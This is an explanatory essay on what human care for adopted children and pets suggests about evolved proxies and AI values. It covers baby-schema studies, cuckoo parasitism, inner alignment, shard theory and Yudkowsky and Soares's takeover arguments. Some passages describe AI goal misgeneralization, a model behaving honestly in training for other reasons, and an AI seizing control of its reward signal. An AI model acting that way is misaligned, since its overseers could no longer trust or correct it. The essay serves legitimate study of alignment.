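# Human care for pets and adopted children as evidence about evolved drives and AI values

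## Why babies, and animals that look like them, move people to care

People put a great deal of effort into caring for children and animals that are not their offspring. A couple may raise a stranger's child to adulthood, and a dog owner may pay for the dog's surgery. Evolutionary biologists have long had to explain this behaviour. More recently, it has become a common example in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

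### Relatedness and the price of help

The puzzle depends on a measure that biologists call inclusive fitness: an individual's genetic success, counting its own offspring and also its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. The weights come from the British biologist W. D. Hamilton. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote his scale, which runs from one for a clone through one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a cousin down to zero for anyone whose relationship is negligible. Hamilton's rule applies the measure to a single act. Selection favours helping when

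*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the gain to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is the relatedness between the two.

Suppose that an act of care costs the carer one future child and allows the recipient to rear four more offspring than it otherwise would. If the recipient is the carer's own child, *r* is 0.5, *rb* comes to 2, and selection favours the act. For a cousin *r* is 0.125 and *rb* only 0.5, so the same act loses; the cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring before it paid. For a stranger *r* is zero and no benefit is large enough. The rule shrinks to 0 > *c*, which means that selection favours helping strangers only where the helper comes out ahead in its own reproduction, for instance because the favour returns. (Biologists often enter a parent's help to its young under the parent's own reproduction instead, but the ranking of the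 three cases does not change.)

Strangers have zero relatedness in Hamilton's sense, even though any two people share nearly all their DNA, because relatedness measures genetic similarity relative to the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the usual formula, *R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*)/(1 − *Q̄*), where *Q* is the chance that helper and recipient carry identical copies of the gene variant behind the behaviour and *Q̄* is the same chance for two random members of the population. If *Q̄* is 0.4 and two siblings match with probability 0.7, their relatedness is 0.3/0.6, or one half. A stranger matches at the average rate, so *R* is zero. Help spread evenly over the population therefore doesn't make the helper's variant more common relative to its rivals.

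### Cues in place of a calculation

An animal cannot inspect another animal's genes, so selection can work only on how it responds to what it senses, such as a smell, a call, a face or a shared nest. A response spreads if it directs help to the right recipients often enough to outweigh the times it goes wrong. The cue that triggers the response is then a proxy, meaning something an evolved or trained system responds to because it used to go along with the result that selection or training favoured.

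*Family ties*, a study of households and social networks, reports a consensus that humans and other primates use association as their main proxy for kinship. A child who sees its mother nursing a baby can take the baby for a sibling without knowing anything about heredity. In *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020) asked 196 people about closeness and conflict with their siblings in childhood. Closer relatedness went with better relations among siblings who had grown up apart, but made no difference to the overall quality of the relationship among those who had lived together, although full siblings in that group remembered more conflict than half-siblings did. Only 21 of the 330 completed questionnaires concerned stepsiblings, so the result is only weak evidence about children with no blood tie.

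When parents rely on a proxy for their chicks' needs, another species can exploit it. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the cuckoo chick throws out its nest-mates, so the foster parents feed only the cuckoo. In 1998 Times Higher Education reported an experiment in which Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble of the University of Cambridge replaced a host's brood with a single blackbird chick. The foster parents brought enough food for one chick. When the researchers played a recording of a cuckoo chick's call beside it, the parents brought enough for a whole brood. A cuckoo chick's rapid call resembles the noise of several hungry nestlings, and bringing more food in response to more noise works well for parents when there is no cuckoo in the nest.

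Cuckoo chicks' begging calls do not make every bird feed more. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood-Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played the calls at barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, which cuckoos seldom use, and expected the parents to feed more. Male swallows fed less than they did in silence or when they heard recordings of swallow chicks. Females also fed less when they heard cuckoos that reed warblers had raised. The cuckoo's call exploits a particular response in particular hosts, so its success with reed warblers does not show that parental care in general is easy to exploit.

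The reed warbler's labour is a clear case of misdirected care, meaning parental behaviour directed at young that bring the carer no genetic or other reproductive benefit. Human cases are harder to classify because people routinely look after one another's children. Biologists call care from individuals other than the parents alloparental care, and species that depend on it cooperative breeders. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has argued that human ancestors lived this way. In a small band, adults who picked up whatever baby was crying would often have been helping younger siblings, nieces and cousins, or the children of people who would later help in return. An adult who warms to a neighbour's baby may therefore be showing a response that brought carers a reproductive benefit, at least when people lived in such bands.

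### Lorenz's baby schema

The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that people recognise what needs their care by a set of bodily features, which he named the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) translates his list, which includes a large head with a domed forehead, big eyes set below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body with a soft and elastic surface, and chubby cheeks. Clumsy movement was added later. Most modern papers also include a small nose and mouth, which are not in his list but do appear in his drawings. The drawings pair a child with a man, and they also pair adult animals: a jerboa with a hare, a Pekinese with a hound, and a robin with a golden oriole. Lorenz argued that an adult animal with the right proportions sets off the same parental feeling as a child, while a young animal without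 them may not.

Lorenz relied on observation and took no measurements. Glocker, Langleben and colleagues ran a controlled test of his idea in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, using photographs of 17 infants. For each infant they made a babyish version, with a rounder face, higher forehead, bigger eyes and smaller nose and mouth, and a less babyish version with the opposite changes, giving 51 pictures including the originals. They kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average so that the faces still looked normal. Of 122 students recruited, the researchers analysed 62 who rated how cute each infant was and 44 who rated how much they would like to take care of it. The babyish versions scored highest on both scales. Men and women agreed about cuteness. Women wanted to take care of the babyish infants more than the originals,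 while men did not, though both sexes ranked the least babyish faces last.

Because the same infant appeared in all three versions, differences in hair, colouring or expression cannot explain the result. But the students responded only with a mouse click, and wanting to care for a picture takes little effort. Some of the research that Kawaguchi and Waller review is closer to actual caregiving. Mothers of more attractive infants play with them more affectionately, and shelter dogs that make the wide-eyed "puppy" expression more often find homes sooner. These findings are correlations, and they lack the control of the altered photographs.

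The same group, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, then looked for the response in the brain. In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), they showed the 51 faces to 16 childless women aged 20 to 28 while a scanner recorded blood flow, a sign of neural activity. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure that neuroscientists link to the anticipation of reward, rose with the babyishness of the face. It differed clearly between the most and least babyish versions, but not reliably between the originals and the least babyish. The infants were other people's, and the researchers suggest that the schema motivates care "regardless of kinship", as one would expect in a cooperative breeder.

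The study tested only 16 women, and another research group that ran comparable tests on mothers found no such difference. Even if the result holds, it doesn't show where the response comes from. All of the women had babysat or grown up with a younger sibling, and Glocker and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effects of natural selection from those of experience and culture.

Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, extended the method to pets and much younger subjects. They altered the faces of human adults, infants, dogs, puppies, cats and kittens to make two versions of each, one more babyish than the other. They showed each pair side by side to 50 British children aged 3 to 6 and tracked their eyes. The children looked longer at the more babyish version whatever the species, but this effect came mostly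 from the adult faces. With infants, puppies and kittens, they looked at neither version longer. In a second experiment, 32 other children and 58 adults rated single pictures for cuteness from 1 to 5, and the more babyish versions scored higher overall.

The differences were small. Children gave the more babyish versions of human infants an average cuteness score of 3.5 and the less babyish versions 3.2, while both versions of adult dogs scored 3.7. The children therefore found a grown dog with its babyish features reduced cuter than a human infant with its babyish features enhanced. Borgi and colleagues conclude that infantile features explain only part of why animals appeal to people.

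There is better evidence that people respond to babies and puppies through the same mechanism. In an experiment that Kawaguchi and Waller describe, people who had been looking at cute infant faces judged the next infant less cute. Cute puppy faces had the same effect on judgements of human infants, which would be surprising if the brain assessed the two separately. The overlap is only partial, however. In a review of research on pets, Borgi and Cirulli report a brain-scanning study in which women looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Both raised activity in regions tied to emotion and reward, but only the pictures of the child activated certain other reward regions that matter in human bonding.

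### Doubts about the schema

Kawaguchi and Waller doubt that the concept of "baby schema", as researchers now use it, can support the evolutionary claims based on it. Some papers use the term for infant faces as opposed to adult ones, others for a degree of cuteness that an adult face can also have, so results obtained under one meaning do not automatically support claims made under the other. Their more serious objection is that nobody has tested whether the facial features that people find cute have any effect on other species. Marmosets will press a lever to see a model infant, and several monkeys look longer at infants than at adults, but chimpanzees judging age from a face rely more on its colour than on its shape.

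Borgi and colleagues enlarged the eyes of dogs and cats because human infants have relatively large eyes. But this didn't make the animals look more like kittens or puppies. Their own measurements of unaltered faces show that kittens' eyes are slightly narrower relative to their faces than adult cats' eyes, and that puppies and adult dogs don't differ. The experiment is therefore evidence about what people like in a dog, but provides little evidence about what makes a mother dog feed her pups. Kawaguchi and Waller think extreme sensitivity to the schema may be unique to humans, whose infants need long care from many adults. That would limit the scope of Lorenz's idea but not refute it, since he never claimed that other animals respond to the schema as people do.

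It is equally unclear whether the response is innate. Three-year-olds already agree with adults to a fair degree about what is cute, but by that age they could have learned the preference from picture books and soft toys. Babies aged 3.5 months and 6 months look longer at adults than at other infants.

Other critics accept that cuteness moves people but dispute what it moves them to do. Borgi and Cirulli (2016) argue in *Pet Face* that a cute face invites social engagement in general, and that a pet serves its owner more as a friend than as a substitute baby. Golonka, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *The construct of cuteness*, collect findings that a purely parental instinct does not easily explain: people call smiles and rounded shapes cute, and shoppers who have just seen cute products choose more indulgent treats for themselves. Steinnes, Blomster and colleagues (2019), in *Too Cute for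 Words*, identify the feeling as *kama muta*, Sanskrit for "moved by love", an emotion they believe arises when a close, sharing relationship suddenly deepens. In two studies with 356 people, videos of cute animals evoked more *kama muta* than videos of creatures such as an anglerfish, and cute animals that nuzzled or fed one another evoked more than cute animals that did not interact.

A rabbit differs from an anglerfish in many ways besides head shape, so the first comparison cannot isolate the effect of the baby schema. Steinnes and colleagues also disagree with Lorenz less than it seems, since they suppose that *kama muta* developed from the responses of parents and kin to small infants. They and Lorenz could both be right about where the feeling came from and still disagree about whether a person stroking a cat today is parenting it or keeping it company.

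People may also find an object slightly cuter when someone is holding it. In *Beyond the baby schema*, Ohashi and Nittono (2026) showed 198 people in Japan and 199 in the United States photographs of a stuffed panda or triceratops and of plain cylindrical pillows, either in a person's hands or on the table in front of them. With the two countries pooled, people rated the held objects cuter, but the effect was tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.02 for touch and 0.80 for the baby schema, and in Japan alone touch made no reliable difference. Comparing stuffed animals with plain pillows does favor the schema. Still, the experiment adds only a minor influence to the features that Lorenz listed and gives no reason to discard them.

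### The parallel with trained AI systems

Engineers train a modern AI system by scoring its behaviour against some standard and repeatedly adjusting its internal parameters in whatever direction raises the score. The finished system need not contain the standard or aim at it, because any internal goal that led to high-scoring behaviour during training would have worked as well. Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system's goals match the standard used to train it.

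The gap may stay hidden until circumstances change. For example, a program trained to find the exit in mazes where the exit is always a green door might learn to seek exits or to seek green, and its makers couldn't tell which from its behavior in those mazes. If the exit were behind a red door, the two goals would lead to different behavior. Alignment researchers call the bad outcome misgeneralization, in which a learned or evolved goal that fitted the old environment departs from the original standard in a new one.

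Over many thousands of generations, natural selection favoured traits that raised human ancestors' inclusive fitness, their success at passing on their genes both directly and through relatives. This left their descendants with a tenderness towards round cheeks and large eyes, which people feel without calculating how closely related they are to the child or animal. People now feel it towards adopted children, lapdogs and cartoon mice, apparently regardless of whether it helps pass on their genes. Some writers on alignment take this as a warning that an AI system's goals could diverge in the same way from the standard used to train it. Others, especially proponents of shard theory, which holds that people build up their values through reward during life, take the lasting love of a child or a dog as evidence that learned values can endure.

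## The case that parental instinct has come loose from its purpose

Some writers take people's tenderness towards adopted babies and lapdogs as a warning about AI. In their analogy, natural selection stands in for an AI company, and people stand in for the AI.

1. Natural selection favoured whatever traits spread their carriers' genes.
2. The people it produced love their children, not their genes, though in ancestral conditions this had much the same effect.
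3. Conditions changed and the two came apart, as with contraception, adoption and pets.
4. Training may likewise give an AI goals that come apart from what its makers wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, cited adoption in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), a dialogue about how an unloving process could produce loving minds. One speaker explains a mother's love by the genes she shares with her children. The other answers that mothers sometimes adopt children "and still love them", and that they love even their biological children for the children's own sake. Yudkowsky then explains that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", meaning that they carry out evolved responses rather than working out what would serve their genes.

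Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the point to AI in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, written as So8res (2022). He claimed that people do not literally aim at inclusive fitness and often trade it for other things, such as art and good food. He separately predicted that if an AI's goals contained goodness only in the way that human goals contain fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

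To support the claim about people, Soares asks readers to imagine that their children are about to move from flesh to silicon and give up their genomes. Someone who cared above all about genetic success would protest that the change destroyed nearly everything of value, but Soares expects that most parents would go on loving their children. He then makes a harsher offer, to kill the reader and use the same atoms to build something that promotes the reader's genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who truly wanted genetic fitness should consider this nearly the best offer possible.

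Soares mentions neither adoption nor pets in the essay, but both are natural extensions of it. Adoption has the advantage that people actually do it. It also avoids an objection that Alex Turner, a founder of shard theory who comments as TurnTrout, raised under the essay. Turner pointed out that nothing in the ancestral past distinguished success at copying DNA from success at copying the same information in another medium, so a parent who is content with silicon children may not have departed from the standard. An unrelated adopted child carries no extra share of the parents' genetic information in any medium. Whether adopting leaves the parents with fewer biological descendants depends on who adopts and why.

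The prediction about AI also depends on the mismatch mattering much. Soares argues that it would, because goals that lead to similar behaviour in ordinary life tend to lead to very different behaviour at the extremes. Loving one's children and wanting copies of one's genes led to similar behaviour on the savanna, but they would lead to different behaviour in parents who had the technology to remake their children. Turner thinks this reasoning proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself that differs only in valuing coffee at $40 a month, and asks whether the two would be at odds once one gained great power. The answer seems to depend on the kind of mismatch. Judged by genetic fitness, a parent of four who also dotes on a spaniel resembles Turner's coffee drinker, while a person who keeps spaniels instead of having children is much closer to what Soares fears.

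### Kindness as an accident of primate history

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, focuses less on love departing from its evolutionary purpose than on how easily love could have turned out differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with someone who winces on seeing another person drop a rock on a toe. They suppose that early humans needed to predict friends and rivals, and that the easiest way to predict another human brain was to use their own as a model. This modelling affected their own feelings, so that other people's pain came to hurt. In their account, friendship grew out of the need for allies and romantic love out of human mating patterns, and these and family love "all blurred together into general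 kindness and goodwill". Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with imaginary aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might recognise one individual as 50 per cent kin and another as 12.5 per cent, the figures that Hamilton's scale gives for a full sibling and a cousin, and never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend beyond relatives.

Love for a stranger's baby or a cat fits this account well, although Yudkowsky and Soares do not use those examples there. They argue that an AI cannot take the same shortcut because it has no toes, feels no pain, and starts training without a humanlike brain to use as a template. It could learn to predict when a person will wince without doing so itself.

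They offer the story as a guess and allow that the real history was probably more complicated. The story also changes the lesson of the analogy. The 2022 essay treats the looseness of human love as a failure by the standard of fitness, while the supplement treats it as the source of much that is good in people. The worry in the supplement is that AI training will not repeat this accident.

Some alignment researchers are more hopeful. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly ‘nice’?* records Paul Christiano's view that AI will plausibly be at least somewhat nice, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a little care may not be reassuring, because a mind's preferences interact. People who want to conserve nature would still, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and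 at least anaesthetise animals that larvae eat alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them in some ways.

Conservation is their example, but dog breeding is a more familiar one. Breeders are fond of dogs, and have bred some small enough to sell as "teacup" dogs. Devoted owners neuter their pets. In both cases, people make the decision without the dogs' consent.

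*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that replies to the book, uses dogs for nearly the opposite purpose. (Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters during training.) Breeders choose which behaviour to reward and in what surroundings, as AI developers do, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. If training resembles breeding more than it resembles natural selection, its prospects look better. But the post also imagines dogs with superhuman intelligence who still love their owners but no longer need them to be human, and who replace humanity with owners that play with them more and love them more deeply.

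### Could selection have aimed at fitness at all?

People may lack a desire for genetic success because their ancestors could not have formed one. Yudkowsky himself observed in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Genes could not make people want something they could not think about, so selection had to work through desires for things like food, sex and babies.

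The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the 2025 book shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, argues that training differs from natural selection on this point. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of human writing, which teaches it what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean. Later training can attach the model's motives to concepts it already has. Carlsmith grants that a system can know what honesty is without caring about it, so he claims only that the early knowledge makes such motives more likely.

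In a forum discussion of the same objection, one participant tested it with surviving grandchildren, a concept early humans surely had. The number of grandchildren tracks fitness far better than a liking for round cheeks does. (Another participant presumed that a child adopted as a baby would count, since ancestral humans had no way to tell the difference.) If having the concept were enough, selection should have produced people who plan their lives around grandchildren. The first participant liked the idea of having a couple of grandchildren, disliked the idea of having a hundred, and admitted caring more, day to day, about reading books.

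The reply was that selection can act on a concept only if genes can strengthen the desire attached to it. For selection to favor a desire for grandchildren, people would have had to sometimes want them and successfully act on plans to get them, and genetic differences would have had to affect how strongly they did so. Genes shape thoughts only through a long chain of development and learning, whereas training directly changes a network's parameters, which are far fewer steps away from its concepts. The participant who brought up grandchildren accepted this difference but still expected training to leave a cluster of rough proxies around the intended goal, because training, like evolution, tends to build on existing machinery.

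This weakens the analogy. Natural selection had no way to make people want fitness itself, but developers may well be able to make a model want to be honest. They still have to find out whether they have succeeded, because a model that understands honesty can behave honestly in training for other reasons.

Carlsmith also doubts that an AI's motives need to be exactly right. Soares's point about extremes applies to a system that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can. A system that reliably refused to deceive or overpower people might be safe to use even if its other motives were peculiar, just as a program can sort photographs of cats well enough without seeing them as people do. Carlsmith still thinks that relying on this would be extremely dangerous with AI smarter than humans.

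Other critics dispute that people have drifted far from fitness. There are about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Through much of history noble families schemed to extend their bloodlines, and contraception can serve fitness when it spares parents a child they could not support. This evidence does not refute Soares's claim about people, which concerns what they want, because a person can leave many descendants without wanting to. It does weaken the idea that proxies fail badly in new conditions, since people took their old instincts into farms and cities and multiplied. Defenders of the analogy can point to falling birth rates, or say that the serious divergence will come only when people have far more power to remake themselves and their children, though that has not happened yet.

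### By whose standard does parental love succeed?

All of this measures parental love against genetic success. In August 2022 a forum contributor called Catnee proposed a different measure in *Thoughts about OOD alignment* (OOD means out-of-distribution, or in circumstances unlike those of training). Catnee observed that modern mothers have access to unlimited food, drugs and virtual-reality headsets, yet do not feed their children to death, give them heroin or keep them in a beautiful simulation. A mother also stays attached to her baby when someone washes it or dresses it in clothes that no ancestral infant wore. By this measure, selection had somehow aligned the mother with the child, and the alignment had lasted in a very different world.

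One commenter objected that people admire this result only because they share the feeling. If a child loses its gonads at age two, the mother's genes would do better if she stopped spending on that child and had another. A mother who stays devoted fails by that standard. The commenter compared Catnee's admiration to a puddle praising the rain for dropping it into a hole that fits it. Yudkowsky had made a related point in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, that love arising from natural selection looks like a miracle only to creatures who already value love.

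Another commenter, Ocracoke, agreed that motherly love was not a triumph of evolution but called it a good example of "robust alignment between the mother's actions and the child's interests". The first commenter then admitted misreading the post.

The disagreement was mostly about how to map the analogy onto AI. A mother devoted to a child who can never reproduce is a warning if AI developers are in the position of natural selection, but she is close to what everyone hopes for if humanity is in the position of the child. The second comparison is flawed because children did not design their mothers. Selection produced maternal love over millions of years, because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. Developers would have to produce the AI's devotion themselves and then depend on it.

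The choice of standard matters more with pets. When someone asked Catnee whether maternal attachment to a dog counted as a failure of alignment, Catnee asked, "alignment to what?" It often is a failure by the standard of fitness, but it is tolerable by the standard of the owner's children, whose welfare pets rarely affect even though they take some of the family's money and time. Catnee would not mind a powerful AI that looked after humanity and had some strange hobby on the side. Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) similarly describes people and their dogs as poorly aligned over resources, since owners overspend and dogs scratch the sofa, but rather better aligned in their preferences, and many owners think the expense worthwhile.

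Catnee's answer depends on pet-keeping remaining a small hobby. A dog is cheaper than a child and stays babyish for longer. It may fail to displace children partly because it is an imperfect substitute that, for example, never learns to talk. A better substitute might compete seriously with children. An AI that cared for humans might likewise find something easier or more satisfying to care for.

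A parent's care may fail more easily when it depends on fewer cues. According to *How evolution succeeds and fails at value alignment*, a bird may stop feeding a healthy chick because one cue is missing, and may feed a cuckoo because the right cues are present. Human mothers respond to a child's appearance, sound and smell, and perhaps later to the child saying that all is well, so no single missing cue stops them from caring. The essay suggests that "I love my child" may be the simple idea that ties all these rewards together. Even if that is right, having many cues seems to make care harder to switch off without limiting it to a parent's own children, since people who respond to all of these cues still grow attached to puppies.

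### Building the instinct on purpose

Catnee wanted researchers to recreate the caring drive in software. They would set simulated "mother" agents to look after simulated young that gradually became more capable, and score each mother by how long her child survived. Researchers would then compare the best carers with agents that had learned only to keep themselves alive, to find out how the two differ and when that difference breaks down. Catnee did not present this as a complete solution. The commenter who had raised the case of the injured child warned that "love" is a simple idea to people but perhaps not to a machine, which might find it simpler to exploit quirks in the simulated child's program. For example, a mother agent might score very well by keeping her child sealed up and motionless.

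Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, brought a similar idea to a much larger audience in August 2025, when he told a Las Vegas conference that AI should have maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He said a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expected most AI "mothers" to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die.

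In *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?*, a mother of two argues that the instinct is neither constant nor safe. Some nights it gives way to exhaustion, and when it lasts beyond childhood it can turn into control disguised as concern. One reader replied that designers could leave out the tiredness and competing desires. Another, playing devil's advocate, suggested house cats as the closest example of a weaker creature that has stably aligned a far more intelligent one, largely by co-opting its maternal instinct. Many cats do live comfortably this way, but their owners decide whether they go outdoors and whether they breed.

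## The case that people learn lasting care from experience

Natural selection does not determine whether a particular person will love dogs. Two sisters can inherit much the same tenderness towards round faces, but one may grow up devoted to dogs while the other, bitten at five, avoids them. Shard theory is an attempt to explain such differences. Its main proponents, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, hold that a person's values are made up of many "shards", context-dependent influences on decisions that are built up by reward during life.

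### How a shard forms

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, uses a friend's smile as its example. The same steps apply to a child and a dog.

1. A toddler pats a neighbour's dog and it licks her hand. Her reward circuitry, the genetically specified parts of the brain that mark some experiences as good or bad, marks this one as good.
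2. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the reward, such as noticing the dog and deciding to reach out. Researchers call this step credit assignment.
3. The next time she sees a dog, those thoughts come more easily and she is likelier to go over to it. She now has a small dog shard, which affects her near dogs and hardly at all in the bath.
4. As she learns to plan, the shard begins to affect choices made with no dog in sight. At ten she walks home the long way, past the neighbour's gate, unless her wish not to be late outweighs it.

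On this account the girl ends up wanting dogs rather than reward. Turner argues that the same reward circuit can teach one child to like lollipops and another to like chocolate, if each has only ever tasted sugar in that form. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuitry as strongly as possible but kill a beloved relative. Most people would refuse to press it, so they are misaligned with their own reward circuitry. Pope is glad of this, because an AI that cared only about reward would probably seize control of its reward signal as soon as it could.

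Pope has also suggested why such attachments last. The parts of the girl's brain that deal with dogs are useful only in a world with dogs, so they should push her away from plans that would leave the world without any. This is conjecture, and children lose many of their enthusiasms. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, a well-studied kind of learning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make what a person learns less tied to the original setting.

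### Evolution and a single lifetime

Pope uses the theory to argue that alignment researchers have been drawing on the wrong comparison. They want to predict how an AI's learning process, reward function and training environment will shape its values. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, separates two relations that might help:

- **Evolution to human values.** Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, and people ended up with the values they have.
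- **One person's learning to that person's values.** A particular learning process, reward circuitry and set of surroundings produced what this person cares about.

Selection never acted on anyone's values directly. It acted on genes, which shaped the learning process and the reward circuitry, which together with experience produced the values. Pope concludes that once we know those intermediate causes, knowing about selection as well adds nothing to a prediction about the person. In the notation of probability,

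*P*(values | learning process, reward circuitry, surroundings, selection) = *P*(values | learning process, reward circuitry, surroundings)

Pope thinks AI training resembles learning within a lifetime more closely than it resembles evolution, because both act directly on the learner, with no genome in between. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a present-day neural network, and experience with AI suggests that this number greatly affects how a system learns. In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope added that brains learn mostly by predicting sensory input and language models by predicting text, with a smaller amount of reward steering the result. He acknowledged that reward operates throughout a human life, while developers have usually added it near the end of training.

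Human learning is also easier to observe than human evolution. Our species evolved once, in conditions that researchers can only partly reconstruct, whereas billions of people have each learned their values from somewhat different experiences, and psychologists can watch children do it now. But nearly all of those people have similar reward circuitry and grew up among other humans, so they are weaker evidence than billions of independent cases would be. Pope concedes that they cover only a tiny region of possible minds and replies that our single evolutionary history covers an even smaller one. His reply is a good reason to prefer human learning to evolution as a guide, but it doesn't show that human learning is a good guide to a mind built in another way.

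In 2022 Pope roughly estimated how much weight each kind of evidence should get. He gave about 66 per cent to human learning, 4 per cent to evolution and 30 per cent to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and results from machine learning. When he expanded the argument into his post, he changed the figures to 60, 4 and 36, and described them as not very deeply considered. He later added a note saying that he had shifted a good deal of weight to machine learning results after learning more about deep learning. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* also ranks lifetime learning above evolution, and ranks experiments on real language models above both.

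### A dog lover with great power

Pope uses human learning mainly to predict what people would do with more power. Someone who grew up with dogs and showed affection for them probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer greatly. If that person gained enormous influence over the future, Pope thinks it very unlikely that they would erase dogs from existence. He claims that greater ability does not by itself turn familiar values into alien ones, though he allows that some people would come to harm by recklessly altering their own minds.

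This runs against Soares's argument that goals which agree in ordinary life diverge at the extremes, but it does not refute it. Nobody has ever held the kind of power that Pope and Soares have in mind, so both rely on intuition about what such a person would do. One critic of Pope argued that the happiness of dogs is not an ultimate goal for most people, who would give it up under enough pressure for whatever they really wanted. A defender answered that some dog lovers would keep it, and that the case is stronger for people who love their families. That seems right, but it makes the prediction depend on how central the attachment is, and a developer would need to know how central an AI's attachments are before trusting it with power.

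In a companion thought experiment, Turner imagines you meeting a version of yourself who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. He thinks the two of you would mostly get along, since neither would want to fill the whole galaxy with your favourite, and you could agree to have bunnies in one part and spiders in another. He takes human values to be a set of bargains among many fairly simple influences, so changing the strength of one leaves a person who is still recognisable and possible to live with.

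However, your double still cares about other people, keeps promises and dislikes fighting after the swap, and these traits make the bargain over the galaxy possible. A double who kept the fondness for bunnies but lost the rewards behind those traits would be a much worse neighbour. The experiment suggests that we could tolerate errors in what an AI finds charming, but it is much weaker evidence that we could tolerate errors in whether the AI cares what we want.

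Pope thought human values arose from a mismatch between reward and what people learned to want, which encouraged him because it showed that such mismatches can produce something good. Joe Collman, a commenter, replied that another run of a similar process might produce creatures that care about one another and not about us. By analogy, he said that if a gun can fire one bullet, he expects it to fire a second, but he doesn't expect the second bullet to hit the first. Turner answered that he and Pope want to understand how people form values well enough to reproduce the parts that matter, rather than rerun evolution and hope for a good result.

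In the Filan interview, Pope compared this with copying a painting. A photograph captures the visible surface more exactly, but a painter who makes a second painting also reproduces things nobody thought to list, such as the brushwork's texture or the smell of the paint. Pope would rather copy the process that produces human values, since nobody can list everything in them. But a painter can succeed without a theory of painting because the painter, brush and canvas already exist. Anyone copying the human process has to decide which parts of the reward circuitry to include.

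### Is the compassion already built in?

One critic argued that the dog example works only because human reward circuitry already contains compassion that persists across environments. Developers would have to find equivalent circuitry for an AI, the critic said, and searching for it would look a lot like evolution.

In reply, Pope pointed to people who are blind from birth. They lack all the built-in rewards that depend on sight, and their brains put the visual cortex to other uses. Blindness was such a handicap in ancestral conditions that evolution had little chance to compensate for it. Yet people born blind grow up with ordinary human values, so Pope inferred that learning values can't depend on delicate settings. He added that slightly stronger rewards for playing with dogs would produce someone who likes dogs slightly more, not someone who wants to cover the universe in tiny dog faces.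 He also argued that reward circuitry cannot contain compassion and can only reward actions that compassion probably caused. If a method that crude works in people, he reasoned, the problem cannot be so hard. Developers, by contrast, can train an AI directly on human judgements.

The tenderness that people blind from birth feel towards children is good evidence that parental feeling doesn't depend on seeing round cheeks and large eyes. But a blind child still hears voices and feels an embrace, and whatever circuits reward affection presumably still work, so blindness removes one source of information without removing the motive. A participant in the same discussion who sympathised with Pope made a more telling comparison with sociopaths, who may have different reward circuitry and so end up with very different values after similar experiences. If so, some parts of the circuitry matter far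 more than others, and an AI's designers would have to supply the parts that matter most.

### Byrnes's innate drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to look for lessons about AI safety, has spent several years trying to identify those parts. In 2022 he divided the brain into a learning part, chiefly the cortex, which acquires nearly all its knowledge after birth, and a steering part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which the genome specifies in detail. The steering part supplies dozens of innate drives, such as hunger. Byrnes thinks compassion and spite also depend on a specific circuit in the steering part, and that a general ability to learn would not produce them on its own.

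No gene can wire the thought "Rover is hurt" to a feeling of distress, because the brain learns the idea of Rover in childhood and stores it in no predictable place. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) proposes another way the two could become connected. In this account, simple detectors in the brainstem respond to things like faces, voices and a human walk. They switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of a member of my own species". The brain then learns to switch on the same signal at the thought of someone who isn't there. While the signal is on, the brain briefly treats any feeling that comes to mind as the other person's. If a further setting marks that person as a friend, their pleasure feels good and their distress feels bad. For an enemy, the effect reverses. The response is stronger when more seems to be at stake.

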